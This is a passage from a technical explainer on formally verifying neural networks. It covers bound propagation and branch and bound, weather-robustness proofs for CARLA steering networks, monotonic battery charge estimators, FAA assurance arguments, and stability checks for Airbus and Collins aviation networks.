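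x − 1 ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2

The first neuron's input is never negative, so ReLU(x) = x exactly. Putting both into the formula for u gives

1.5x ≤ u ≤ x + 1

On [0, 2] this is the true range [0, 3], and the limit of 3.5 follows without any cutting.

The lines do not always fit so well. If the second neuron's weight is −3 instead of −1, the command rises to 2 at x = 1 and falls back to 1 at x = 2. The same lines now give u ≤ 3 − x, which reaches 3 at x = 0, so this rule cannot prove a limit of 2.5 in one step even though the limit is true. After a cut at x = 1, no neuron changes sign within a piece, so the network is linear on each piece and the bounds are exact. Testing this network only at x = 0 and x = 2 would give outputs of 0 and 1 and miss the peak of 2 at x = 1.

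Repeated cutting is called branch and bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe the general method: split the problem, compute bounds for each part, discard the parts where the property holds, and split the rest again. A split can divide the range of an input, as here, or separate the case where a neuron's input is positive from the case where it is negative.

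### Why large networks and wide input sets cost more

For a network with m layers of n neurons, a CROWN calculation takes time proportional to m²n³. Doubling the number of layers quadruples the time, and doubling the neurons per layer multiplies it by eight. Even so, Zhang and colleagues needed only about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

The problem becomes hard when one pass does not settle the answer. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the smallest of the four steering networks has 5,152 ReLUs. The exact problem is NP-hard, so solving it probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

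Most neurons need no split, because their input keeps the same sign over the whole input domain. Widening the domain makes more neurons' inputs change sign, and it also widens the gap between the two lines at each of those neurons. Bunel and colleagues accordingly found that the difficulty of verification depends on both the size of the permitted input change and the size of the network.

Both effects persist in current tools, although training can offset them. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification contest, on image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, 6.6% of the properties timed out for one network and 14.3% for a wider version. At 8/255, only 1.3% timed out for either width, but those networks had been trained to withstand the larger change. That training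 reduced their accuracy on unaltered images to about 57%, compared with about 84% for the networks tested at 2/255.

Splitting input ranges also becomes infeasible when there are many inputs, since halving the range of each of k inputs produces 2^k pieces. The smaller steering networks take 84 × 28 colour pixels, or 7,056 numbers, as input. Ghalan and colleagues avoided this problem by letting only one number vary.

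### One number for the strength of the weather

Ghalan and colleagues used two CARLA maps, a highway loop and a 2.3 km lap of an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road they trained one small network in clear weather only and a second, "mixed-trained" small network in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. A conventional path-following program supplied the correct steering. They first trained a larger Nvidia-type network on this steering, then used it as the teacher for the small networks. During training the networks also drove the route themselves, and whenever one strayed, they added the program's correction to the training data for the next round.

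The two highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The arterial networks needed larger images to pass their driving tests and have 50,944 and 101,888, so the largest is nearly the size of its teacher. All four networks output only a steering command, every 0.2 s, while a separate controller holds the car at 20 mph (8.94 m/s).

The usual input domain, a small neighbourhood around a recorded image, does not suit changes of weather. A neighbourhood large enough to turn day into night would also admit vast numbers of images that no camera could produce, and the resulting bound would reveal nothing about driving at night. Ghalan and colleagues instead had the simulator render each scene twice from the same camera position, once in clear weather and once with the disturbance, and blended the two:

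x(s) = x_clear + s(x_disturbed − x_clear), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

At s = 0 the network receives the clear image, and at s = 1 it receives the fully disturbed one. The verifier divides the range of s into 16 pieces and bounds the steering on each. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the permitted deviation.

They tried other disturbance sets first. A standard optical formula for fog matched CARLA's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. This was the most instructive failure, because it showed that a disturbance that looks realistic to a person can still affect the network unrealistically. A collection of real photographs pairs each bad-weather view with a clear one, but the two come from separate drives, so they differ in viewpoint as well as weather. They had to leave out rain because CARLA renders it with an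 element that changes randomly over time.

### From room in the lane to a steering tolerance

The limit given to the verifier must be on steering, but safety depends on the car's position in its lane. The lane is 3.500 m wide and the simulated Tesla Model 3 is 2.164 m wide including its mirrors, so a centred car has (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m of clearance on each side.

The kinematic bicycle model converts this distance into an angle. It treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels roll without slipping. At speed v, with distance L between the axles, a small constant steering error e (in radians at the front wheels) turns the car at a rate of ve/L. After t seconds the car points vet/L away from the lane's direction and is moving sideways at v times that angle. Adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives

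y = v²T²e / (2L)

Setting y to 0.668 m gives the largest error the car can tolerate for that long:

e = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84°

The network outputs steering as a fraction of the 70° maximum, so the 0.84° tolerance becomes 0.84/70 = 0.0120. An error of this size accelerates the car sideways at 0.39 m/s², about an eighth of the limit in ISO 11270.

Ghalan and colleagues directly measured every quantity in this calculation except the persistence time, T = 1.85 s, which represents how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. They fitted T on the highway, from the size of the steering bias at which laps began to fail, and used the same value on the arterial.

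### Sustained deviation instead of the peak

The tolerance applies to a sustained error. An error five times as large that lasts for one command moves the car only 4 cm sideways before the network can correct it using the next image. When Ghalan and colleagues tested the single worst image against the tolerance, they rejected networks that drove cleanly. The test also put two of the cases in the wrong order, which no other threshold would have corrected.

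They therefore average the deviation from clear-weather steering over the whole lap, using one camera position for every eighth command. The strength s may differ from position to position. A network passes if no choice of strengths pushes the average beyond 0.0120 in either direction.

The arterial has 133 such positions. Ten strengths at each would make 10^133 combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues call impossible to drive or to sample. The calculation takes only 133 × 16 = 2,128 bounds and a few minutes on one graphics processor, because the largest possible average is the average of the largest deviations at each position. For the same reason, a tester could come close to the same worst case without a proof by running the network on ten blends per position, 1,330 images in all, but would lack the proof's certainty about the strengths between those ten.

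Averaging over a whole lap can also hide a large error at a single position. A lap of the arterial takes about four minutes, but an error at the tolerance uses up the room in the lane in only 1.85 s. Suppose a network turned the wheels to their full 70° at one of the 133 positions and did not deviate at the others. Its average deviation would be 1/133 = 0.0075, and it would pass. An average over every two-second stretch of road would match the derivation better, but the positions would have to be closer together than the present 1.6 s.

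### Results for the four networks

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The table gives the greatest distance between the car's centre and the lane's centre, which must stay within 0.668 m, and whether the verifier proved the limit on average deviation. Clear weather needs no proof because the deviation is zero by definition.

| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
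| Highway, clear-trained | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, proved | 0.26 m, proved | 0.16 m, proved |
| Arterial, clear-trained | 0.42 m | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not proved | 0.30 m, not proved | 0.67 m, proved |

The proof and the driving results agree in ten of the twelve cases with a disturbance, including all six on the highway and four of the six on the arterial. The arterial is the fairer test because the persistence time came from highway laps. The clearest failure is the clear-trained arterial network at night, whose bound is 13 times the tolerance.

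Both disagreements concern the mixed-trained arterial network, which stayed in its lane in fog and at night although the verifier could not prove the limit. Ghalan and colleagues found counterexamples, so the proofs did not fail merely because the bounds were too loose. In these counterexamples, the strength of the fog or darkness varies along the road in a way that pushes the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. No single strength applied to the whole lap does this. Real fog is patchy, but its patches are unlikely to be arranged so that every change pushes the steering the same way.

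The same network's result in low sun is more worrying. The verifier proved the limit, yet the car used all 0.67 m of its room. The proof covers only the deviation from the network's own clear-weather steering, and in clear weather the network already strayed by 0.40 m. If the two errors occurred at the same place, only 0.27 m would remain for the disturbance, and the tolerance would shrink from 0.0120 to about 0.005.

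Ghalan and colleagues give the most emphasis to two cases in which the deviation is largest at a strength between clear weather and the full disturbance. For the clear-trained arterial network in fog, the average deviation is 0.69 of the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 at s = 0.41. In low sun, it is 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60. A check at full strength alone would have passed both cases, even though the car left its lane on every lap in both. They conclude that the failure lay between the tested strengths.

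A peak at some other strength cannot explain these failures, because the car left the lane in full fog and full low sun, where the calculated deviation was well within the tolerance. Averaging is a more likely cause, since an error to the left in one bend cancels an error to the right in another. The images may also matter, because once the car has drifted, the camera records the road from positions that the calculation did not include. The verifier's verdict was right in these two cases, but probably for the wrong reason. On the highway, full strength was always the worst single strength.

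The arterial seems hard for any network of this kind to drive in fog. Ghalan and colleagues tried sixteen more mixed-trained networks on it, with two widths and eight random starting points for each width, and none passed a somewhat stricter driving test. Even the teacher used 70–77% of the available room in fog. The road's tightest bends have a radius of 22–27 m, compared with 45–63 m on the highway.

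### What the proof rests on

The verdicts depend strongly on the persistence time T, because the tolerance is proportional to 1/T². Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway verdict holds over a 1.7-fold range of T that includes 1.5 s, a typical human reaction time to a surprise. They make no such claim for the arterial. At 1.5 s the tolerance would be about 50% larger. Both counterexamples for the mixed-trained network would then fall within it, and so would the clear-trained network's worst single strength in fog, even though that network left the lane.

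Speed has the same effect as T. At 30 m/s (about 67 mph), with everything else unchanged, the tolerance would be 0.0011, less than a tenth of the value at 20 mph, so the proofs on the "highway" do not apply at highway speeds.

An equal blend of a clear image and a foggy one shows the distant road much more clearly than real fog of half the density would. Light from an object in fog fades exponentially with distance. Suppose full fog lets through 90% of the light from a nearby lane marking and 10% from a distant one. Fog of half the density would let through 95% and 32%, while the blend corresponds to 95% and 55%. A blend of day and night is even stranger, since it combines faint daylight with faint headlight beams. The peak at s = 0.41 is therefore a prediction about blended images. Rendering thinner fog in CARLA and driving through it would test the prediction, but Ghalan and colleagues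 leave such drives to later work.

The method also depends on the simulator for its data, because a real drive cannot provide a clear and a foggy image from exactly the same camera position. The proved property is of the steering network alone, and only the bicycle model links it to the car's path.

### Learned image spaces

Another way to keep the input domain small and realistic is to learn it from images. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) trained one network to compress each 80 × 64 greyscale image from CARLA into eight numbers and another, the decoder, to rebuild the image from them. They joined the decoder to the steering network, so the verifier only has to handle eight inputs instead of a whole image. A typical property is that the steering command is never to the left for any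 input in the region that represents right-hand bends.

For two steering networks, α,β-CROWN proved all five such properties on clean images in less than a second each. Checking the pixels directly took several times as long. When brightness could vary by 20% in either direction, one of the five properties failed for the smaller network.

These proofs cover only the images the decoder can produce, which may not include everything a camera can see. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that a rebuilt image leads to nearly the same steering command as the original, and aim for a difference of about 1%. This difference is easy to measure on recorded images but unknown for others. Their eight numbers also have no fixed physical meaning, whereas s represents the strength of a named condition.

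Later researchers disagree about what to do with such numbers. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that numbers without physical meaning force a verifier to consider far more images than the camera produces. They removed these numbers, so that their model generates exactly one image for each state of the car, and used the model for closed-loop verification of a braking system in CARLA. This gives tighter bounds, but the model cannot account for fog or a change of light.

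Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, restore the variation as a few physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. Their closed-loop procedure settled more than 80% of the possible starting states in a colour-camera version of an emergency braking problem, for which no one had previously reported a verification result. Their guarantee, too, applies to a real car only to the extent that the image model is accurate.

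## State of charge that may only fall: battery estimators

A battery's state of charge is the charge left in it as a percentage of what it can hold. Phones show it beside the battery symbol, and electric cars use it to calculate remaining range. No sensor measures it directly. In *Combining AI with Model based Design*, a set of slides for MathWorks, the maker of the engineering software MATLAB, Gado (2022) proposes a "virtual sensor", a program that estimates the state of charge from voltage, current and temperature.

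The simplest such program adds up the current that has flowed, which engineers call coulomb counting:

s(t) = s(0) − (1/Q) ∫ I dt

Here s is the state of charge as a fraction, Q the battery's capacity and I the current, positive during discharge. A fully charged cell with a capacity of 2 ampere-hours (Ah) that delivers 2 A is empty after one hour. Any error in the starting value remains in the estimate, and errors in the current sensor accumulate. For this cell, a constant sensor error of 0.02 A shifts the estimate by one percentage point every hour.

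Voltage can also indicate charge, but the relation between the two changes with temperature and age. MathWorks' *Battery State of Charge Estimation Using Deep Learning* gives this as the reason estimation is still difficult, and adds that electrochemical models usually need precise parameters and knowledge of the battery's composition. A neural network can learn the relation from recorded cycles instead.

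### The property and its assumptions

A gauge that climbs while a phone plays a film is wrong, whatever the true charge may be. MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning* states the property for this case: the state of charge should rise while the phone is plugged in and charging, and fall while it is unplugged and in use. With ŝ for the estimate, the property reads:

discharging from t₁ to t₂ implies ŝ(t₂) ≤ ŝ(t₁)

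charging from t₁ to t₂ implies ŝ(t₂) ≥ ŝ(t₁)

This is monotonicity in time, so a single log can show a violation, even if nobody knows the true charge.

The property assumes that the software correctly detects whether the battery is charging or discharging. Driving does not always discharge an electric car's battery, because regenerative braking (slowing the car with its motor) recharges it. Suppose a long descent returns 3 kWh to a 60 kWh battery. The true charge rises by 5 percentage points, but an estimator that treats all driving as discharge cannot show the gain. If its estimate was correct at the top, its estimate is at least 5 points too low at the bottom.

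That error is at least on the cautious side. Mistaking discharging for charging is worse, because the gauge then cannot fall while the battery drains. This can happen when a phone uses more power than a weak charger supplies and the software takes "plugged in" to mean "charging". The software should therefore set the mode from the direction of the battery current, although a small sensor error can reverse the sign when the current is near zero.

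Whether the property holds also depends on how "full" is defined. If it means the charge stored at the start of the cycle, the true state of charge can only fall during discharge. Some engineers might instead define it as the charge the battery can deliver at its present temperature. A cold battery that warms up in use could then gain a few percentage points while discharging, and a correct reading would violate the property.

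### Forcing the sign

*AI Verification* (Woss, 2026) provides MathWorks code for networks that satisfy properties such as monotonicity by design. One example, *Battery State of Charge Estimation Using Monotonic Neural Networks*, trains one network for charging and another for discharging. According to the description of the code on Ecosyste.ms, each network predicts the rate at which the state of charge changes, rather than the state of charge itself, and the design forces this rate to be positive for the charging network and negative for the discharging one.

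During discharge, an estimator of this kind can work as follows:

1. The network reads the measurements and computes a number z, which may have either sign.
2. A final function turns z into a rate r that is never negative, for example r = max(0, z).
3. The estimator subtracts the change from its last value: ŝ(t + Δt) = ŝ(t) − rΔt.

If the gauge is at 40% and z is 0.02 points per second, the reading one second later is 39.98%. If z is −0.02, the rate becomes zero and the gauge stays at 40%. During charging, the estimator adds the change instead.

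Unlike the design with non-negative weights in the first section, this one leaves the weights unconstrained, because the final function alone guarantees the sign. The network can therefore learn whatever response to voltage and temperature fits the data. The guarantee holds for every input, including readings from a broken sensor.

Rounding cannot break this guarantee, but it can stop the estimate from falling at all. Suppose a full battery drains evenly over 100 hours and the software updates the estimate 100 times a second. Each update should subtract about 0.000000028 from a value that starts at 1. In single-precision arithmetic, which many small controllers use, that is too little to change the stored number, so the gauge would read 100% until the battery was empty and still satisfy the property.

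### A gauge that falls at the right rate and is still wrong

Suppose the true charge is 40%, the estimate is 60%, and both fall by 20 points an hour. After two hours the battery is empty, but the estimate is 20%. The estimate never rose, so it satisfied the monotonicity property, but a driver who relied on it would have expected another hour of charge.

The construction cannot repair this error, because it only adds changes to a starting value. If the starting value is wrong by e₀ and the predicted rate by at most δ, then

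|ŝ(t) − s(t)| ≤ e₀ + δt

With a starting error of 2 points and a rate error of half a point per hour, the estimate can be 7 points off after ten hours. A network that computes the state of charge directly from recent measurements does not accumulate errors this way, but its estimates may jump.

Like the controller that always outputs zero, a gauge stuck at 80% also passes.

The forced sign can prevent a correct revision. If the gauge reads 30% during discharge and better evidence puts the true charge at 45%, the estimator cannot raise its estimate. At best, it can hold at 30% until the battery has drained to that level, and the driver may make an unnecessary charging stop. An estimate that is too high is more dangerous during discharge, and the property allows the estimator to correct it at once. During charging, the estimator can correct upwards, which helps to avoid overcharging, but not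 downwards. A reading that is too high when the driver plugs in can therefore still be too high when the driver sets off.

One remedy is to let the estimator reset when the battery is at rest, because a cell's voltage indicates its charge more reliably then. The property must be written to apply only between resets, or a check of the log will report every correction as a fault.

An error bound deals with the wrong starting value directly:

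|ŝ(t) − s(t)| ≤ ε

With ε at 5 points, the gauge can read at most 5% when the battery is empty, and the estimate of 60% for a true 40% would violate the bound from the start. The bound alone would still let the reading climb from 36% to 44% while the true charge stays close to 40%. Monotonicity rules out that climb during discharge.

The forced sign guarantees monotonicity for all inputs, but engineers can check an error bound only against the true charge, which is available only for batteries measured in a laboratory. The evidence for the bound is therefore limited to the batteries, temperatures and loads in those tests.

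An engineer could also build in part of the error bound by restricting the rate to a narrow range, not just fixing its sign. For example, the final function could keep the rate between 0.95 and 1.05 times I/Q, the rate that coulomb counting gives. The output then couldn't stay constant during discharge, and over one complete discharge the network could add at most 5 percentage points to the error of plain coulomb counting. Errors in the starting value and in the capacity Q, which shrinks as the battery ages, would remain.

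### Checking an ordinary network afterwards

Many engineers train an ordinary network and then test it. The car-parts maker Marelli chose a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type that carries information forward from earlier measurements. MathWorks reports that the reference values for the state of charge came from coulomb counting. These values include any error from the current sensor, so a network that matches them closely can still be wrong.

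MathWorks' *Define Requirements for Battery State of Charge Estimation* shows how to write requirements for such a network. The data must cover ambient temperatures of −10, 0, 10 and 25 °C. The network must take three inputs, produce one output, reach a suitable accuracy and recognise inputs unlike its training data. Further requirements apply to the simulation model, the generated code and the code on the final hardware. None of the listed requirements concerns whether the estimate rises or falls, although MathWorks treats monotonicity as a reasonable requirement in its other battery example. The company describes the list as a small illustration and expects a safety-critical system to need many more.

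The accuracy requirement in MathWorks' *Test and Verify Deep Learning Network for Battery State of Charge Estimation* limits the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, to 0.05, or 5 percentage points, at each of the four temperatures. This is much weaker than requiring every error to be at most 5 points. An estimator that is exactly right 99% of the time and wrong by 50 points the rest of the time has an RMSE of 0.05. Real estimators also have a gap between average and worst error, though a smaller one. Singirikonda and Obulesu report an RMSE of 1.14% and a maximum error of 6.65% for theirs.

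A low RMSE does not imply monotonicity either. If a battery discharges in an hour and the gauge updates every second, the true charge falls by 0.028 percentage points per update. Noise of a tenth of a point is enough to make the reading rise repeatedly. To test an ordinary network for monotonicity, an engineer would have to allow small rises, smooth the output or compare readings further apart.

To produce unfamiliar inputs, MathWorks simulated a failing voltage sensor. In 40 recordings of 500 steps each, the voltage drifted downwards until it was too low by a fifth of its normal range. A separate detector had to classify at least 90% of all recordings correctly as altered or unaltered, and it reached 91.95%. How good this result is depends on the proportion of altered recordings. If 40 of 400 recordings were altered, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 90%.

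Formal methods can cover a whole range of noise instead of such samples. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) calculates bounds on a trained charge estimator's output at each time step for all sensor noise within stated limits. A step counts as robust if the bounds lie inside an allowed band. A second measure gives the fraction of the output range that lies inside the band. If the possible outputs run from 38% to 46% and the band from 35% to 45%, the step fails the first measure but scores 7/8 on the second.

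Pal and colleagues also define monotonicity, but apply it only to their other case, the remaining life of a turbine engine. They may have left it out for the battery because its charge rises and falls in normal use, whereas an engine's remaining life should only fall.

A road trial can add evidence without putting the driver at risk. The battery company Gotion trained a network to estimate the state of charge while a vehicle is charging. Jones's *Onboard Battery Pack State of Charge Estimation Using a Trained Neural Network* describes how the company ran it in test vehicles as a "shadow" strategy within the existing software. Engineers could search the logs from such a trial for readings that fall during charging and for large disagreements with the established estimator.

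### A backup battery for flight recorders

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives a much fuller list of requirements. The team, led by GE's research laboratory, designed a battery monitor for a flight data recorder's backup power supply, to avoid unnecessary charging cycles and so extend the time between maintenance visits. When the aircraft's own power drops below 18 V, the battery must keep the recorder running for ten minutes. The FAA's standard for these supplies treats a loss of backup power as a minor failure, which places the software at assurance level D, where A is the strictest.

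The monitor contains two networks. One estimates the state of health, which is the battery's present full capacity as a percentage of its capacity when new. If this estimate is below 70%, the monitor indicates that the battery needs maintenance. The other network estimates the state of charge, and the monitor orders a full recharge if that estimate is 30% or less.

The charge network takes 25 inputs: battery voltage and current, load voltage and current, and temperature, each at five points in time. The data came from NASA, which had repeatedly charged and discharged four lithium-ion cells until their capacity fell from 2 Ah to about 1.4 Ah. Paul and colleagues trained the network on discharge data from one cell and tested it on the other three.

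The charge network outputs the state of charge directly. Appendix A of the study lists 20 requirements for the power supply and 29 for the monitor's software, but none of them prevents the estimate from rising during discharge.

This omission probably matters little here. The monitor uses the estimate only to start a recharge at 30% and end it at 99%. Once started, a recharge continues to the upper threshold, so a small rise at 31% does not cancel it. The main danger is an estimate that is too high. If the true charge is 20% and the network reports 40%, the monitor does not start a recharge, and the recorder may lose power before the ten minutes are up. The requirements address this by limiting the error to 3 points at the 30% threshold, which is more useful here than monotonicity.

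The design has other, more serious weaknesses. The monitor relies on the charge estimate to end a recharge, but the network learned only from discharging cells. The health network's training data are also incomplete. One requirement is that they cover every state of health from 0% to 100%, with no gap larger than half a percentage point. NASA stopped its tests at about 70%, so the network had few or no examples of batteries below the level at which it must call for maintenance.

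Paul and colleagues also translated the requirements into a controlled form of English that software can process. Appendix A requires the power supply to start a recharge when the estimated charge is below 30%, but the machine-readable version gives 35%. A tool that checked the design against this version would have checked the wrong threshold.

### Keeping unfamiliar inputs out

The design places an input conditioner in front of each network, using conventional code to stop abnormal inputs from reaching it. A limiter after the network stops abnormal outputs. Conditioning matters because a network's estimates can be badly wrong for inputs unlike its training data. The forced sign would still hold for such inputs but would not make the estimate accurate.

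The written requirements include range checks under which the monitor must indicate a failure if the battery voltage is outside 0 to 40 V, the current outside 0 to 3 A or the temperature outside −15 to 55 °C. These ranges are much wider than those in the training data. The cell used to train the charge network ran between 4.2 V and about 2.7 V, so a reading of 20 V would pass the check even though the training data contained nothing like it. A real backup supply would connect several cells in series, so the software would at least have to convert the pack's voltage to that of a single cell.

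Separate range checks also miss unusual combinations. A reading of 2.8 V is normal near the end of a discharge at 2 A. The same voltage with no current is probably outside the training data, because a cell's voltage recovers when the load is removed, but the voltage and current would each pass their own check. Paul and colleagues conclude that the design must not leave decisions to the network when a combination of inputs falls outside the training data. A detector like the one MathWorks tested could look for such combinations, but it would raise some false alarms and miss some faults.

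### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Aviation software standards assume that engineers can trace a program back to its requirements, which is difficult for a network trained on data. The FAA and NASA have therefore worked on an alternative called the overarching properties. A product must have all three:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely describe what the product should do.
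- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Daw and Holloway stress that the three names are only labels and that their meaning comes from the definitions. Innocuity, for example, does not mean that the whole product is harmless.

If the battery monitor's specification had no monotonicity requirement, the question would be whether the specification matches what the designers intended. A charge estimate that was off by 10 points at −15 °C would make the monitor incorrect, because its tolerance at the recharge threshold is 3 points.

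Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show for a network. In a conventional program, an engineer can find a function that no requirement calls for, then examine or delete it. In a network, the same weights produce the wanted behaviour and any unwanted behaviour, so nobody can identify which weights are surplus.

Paul and colleagues propose an indirect argument. Engineers list every way the network's component could contribute to a hazard, write requirements that counter each of these failures, and show that the component meets the requirements. If all three steps succeed, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect. Paul and colleagues call this an ad hoc solution. It depends on the list of failures being complete, and for level D they propose that a reviewer confirm that it is. They set out the argument for the charge network but did not collect the evidence for it.

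A property that holds for every input can support this argument. If the list of failures includes "the estimate rises during discharge", the forced sign rules out that failure whatever the weights are, so nobody has to find the part of the network that might cause it. An estimate that is 20 points too high would need a separate entry in the list and separate evidence.

The project has since moved to a more dangerous application. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), the team again considered two battery monitors but chose a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. They assumed assurance level A because a failure could be catastrophic.

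This case changed the argument for innocuity. A network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary input that was not in its training data, and the component cannot detect the error by itself. In the revised argument, engineers can therefore counter a failure with requirements on the equipment that receives the network's output. In the example, three cameras feed three separate networks, and the flight management system must announce a fault when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This helps only if the networks make different mistakes, and networks trained on the same images could agree on a wrong position. The team also leaves open how to define an abnormal input for inputs as complex as images.

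The 2023 battery monitor already had a simple safeguard outside its networks. It must call for maintenance whenever the measured battery voltage is below 17 V, regardless of the two estimates. This check could reveal that a battery with a reading of 20% is nearly empty, but perhaps only after the aircraft has lost its main power.

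## Monotonicity and stability put to a solver: bearing life, braking distance and wildfire detection

A battery estimator with a forced sign is monotone whatever parameters training produces. Most industrial networks aren't built this way, so engineers have to use a verifier to check whether they are monotone. Aviation companies have done this for networks that estimate the remaining life of a bearing, the distance an aircraft needs to brake, and the likelihood that an infrared image shows a wildfire. The most worrying result was for the wildfire detector, where the verifier found violations of monotonicity for 44% of the test images.

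### The remaining life of a bearing

An airline can replace a bearing after a fixed number of flight hours, or it can estimate how many hours the bearing has left and replace it when necessary. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, trained a convolutional network (one that slides the same small filters along its whole input) to make this estimate. The network's input is a window of time covering several condition indicators, which are quantities that change as the bearing wears.

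The network became the test case for ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a joint project of Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that published its report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimate is used for maintenance on the ground. An error therefore cannot mislead a pilot in flight, but an estimate that is too high could keep a worn bearing in service.

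The project checked stability, robustness and monotonicity. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains the first two for aviation networks in general. Stability concerns small disturbances around the training data, and robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the operating envelope. For a test window x, a stability property can take this form:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ|xᵢ| for every input i implies |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

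With δ = 5% and ε = 10 hours, a reading of 2.0 could vary between 1.9 and 2.1, and an estimate of 200 hours would have to stay between 190 and 210.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) uses monotonicity in an unusual sense, applying it to the whole sequence of values that one indicator takes during the time window. Suppose a vibration indicator reads 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. Raising every reading by 10% gives 1.10, 1.21 and 1.43, which a more worn bearing might produce, so the estimated life should not rise. Raising only the middle reading would look more like a sensor fault than wear, and it is less clear how the network should respond.

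Ideally, these properties would hold for every possible input. To make verification feasible, Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with a set of local ones, each covering the area around one point in the test dataset. Together, these areas make up very little of the input space. If a network had 20 inputs scaled from 0 to 1 and each proof covered 0.05 in either direction, one proof would cover 0.1²⁰ of the space, and a thousand proofs at most 10⁻¹⁷. But real bearings produce only a tiny part of all possible readings, so the test points may represent them well. Kirov and colleagues leave empirical evidence for this and a bound on the approximation to future work.

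The project checked the local properties in two steps. Abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes bound propagation, proves the properties it can. Simulation then searches for counterexamples by running the network on particular inputs. A property that neither step settles remains open. Because the properties are local, the proofs cover inputs near the recorded data, and the project did more to demonstrate a method than to establish that the estimator is safe. EASA names scalability as the main obstacle to wider use.

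Kirov and Rollini (2024) released trained models, sample properties and test data with *Benchmark* so that others could try verifiers on the problem. In the version that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 verification contest, the disturbances range from 5% to 40% and the monotonic shifts from 5% to 20%. Sensor noise would probably cause disturbances far smaller than 40%, so the hardest cases test the verifiers as much as the network.

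### Stability counts for an aircraft structure

Airbus has published detailed counts for a similar stability property. Its maintenance programmes often assume that all aircraft in a fleet have had a similar, demanding history. Fitting a programme to each aircraft would require knowing the stresses its structure has sustained, but physical simulations are too slow to calculate these routinely. Airbus therefore trained surrogates, neural networks that approximate these simulations. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues examined research prototypes that predict 81 stresses from 216 loads.

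The stability property lets all loads change at once, each by up to 5%. Each predicted stress may then change by at most 5%, or by at most 1 unit if its magnitude is 10 units or less. The exception is needed because 5% of a stress near zero would leave almost no tolerance. It also makes the tolerance drop abruptly above 10 units, so a stress of 10 may change by 1 but a stress of 10.1 by only 0.505.

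The team checked 1,000 test points in three stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. An adversarial attack follows the network's gradients towards the change of loads that pushes a stress furthest out of its band. It found violations at 442 points.
2. Bound propagation proved stability at 554 of the other 558 points.
3. An exact solver proved the remaining four.

The whole sequence took 16.6 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for the exact solver alone. For a network trained for 500 passes through the data instead of two, the attack found 448 violations and the sequence took 320 seconds. The longer training did not make the network more stable, and it left 23 points for the slow final stage.

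A point fails if any one of its 81 stresses leaves its band, so a failure rate near 45% can arise even when each stress rarely fails. If the stresses failed independently, a failure rate of 0.7% for each would make 43% of the points fail. In practice the failures cluster, and *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) found that about 40% of the outputs caused problems while most were naturally robust.

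Some violations may also reflect correct physics. Suppose a stress equals the difference between two opposing loads of 1,000 and 900 units. If the first rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the difference goes from 100 to 195. A perfect surrogate would reproduce this 95% increase and therefore violate the property. An engineer should therefore run the reference simulation at some of the counterexamples before retraining the network to be smoother.

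Ducoffe has tried such retraining. One method adds disturbed examples to the training data. Another, certified training, computes bounds on the outputs during training and penalises the network when those bounds leave the permitted band. For the five most troublesome outputs, each with its own network, certified training cut the attack's success rate by 5–10% compared with the earlier models.

### How much of the input space breaks the rule: braking distance

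Runway excursions during landing make up about 20% of air transport accidents, according to Urban (2024), in *Abstract Interpretation-Based Certification of Hyperproperties for High-Stakes Machine Learning Software*. An onboard computer could warn the crew if it could estimate how far the aircraft would roll before stopping. Airbus has reference models for this, but they need too much memory, computing power and time to run on board, according to Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*; a neural network can take their place.

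The property is partial monotonicity, which requires monotonicity in only some of the inputs. If a brake's condition worsens and everything else stays the same, the estimated braking distance must not get shorter. A pilot who received a shorter estimate because of a damaged brake might accept a runway that is too short.

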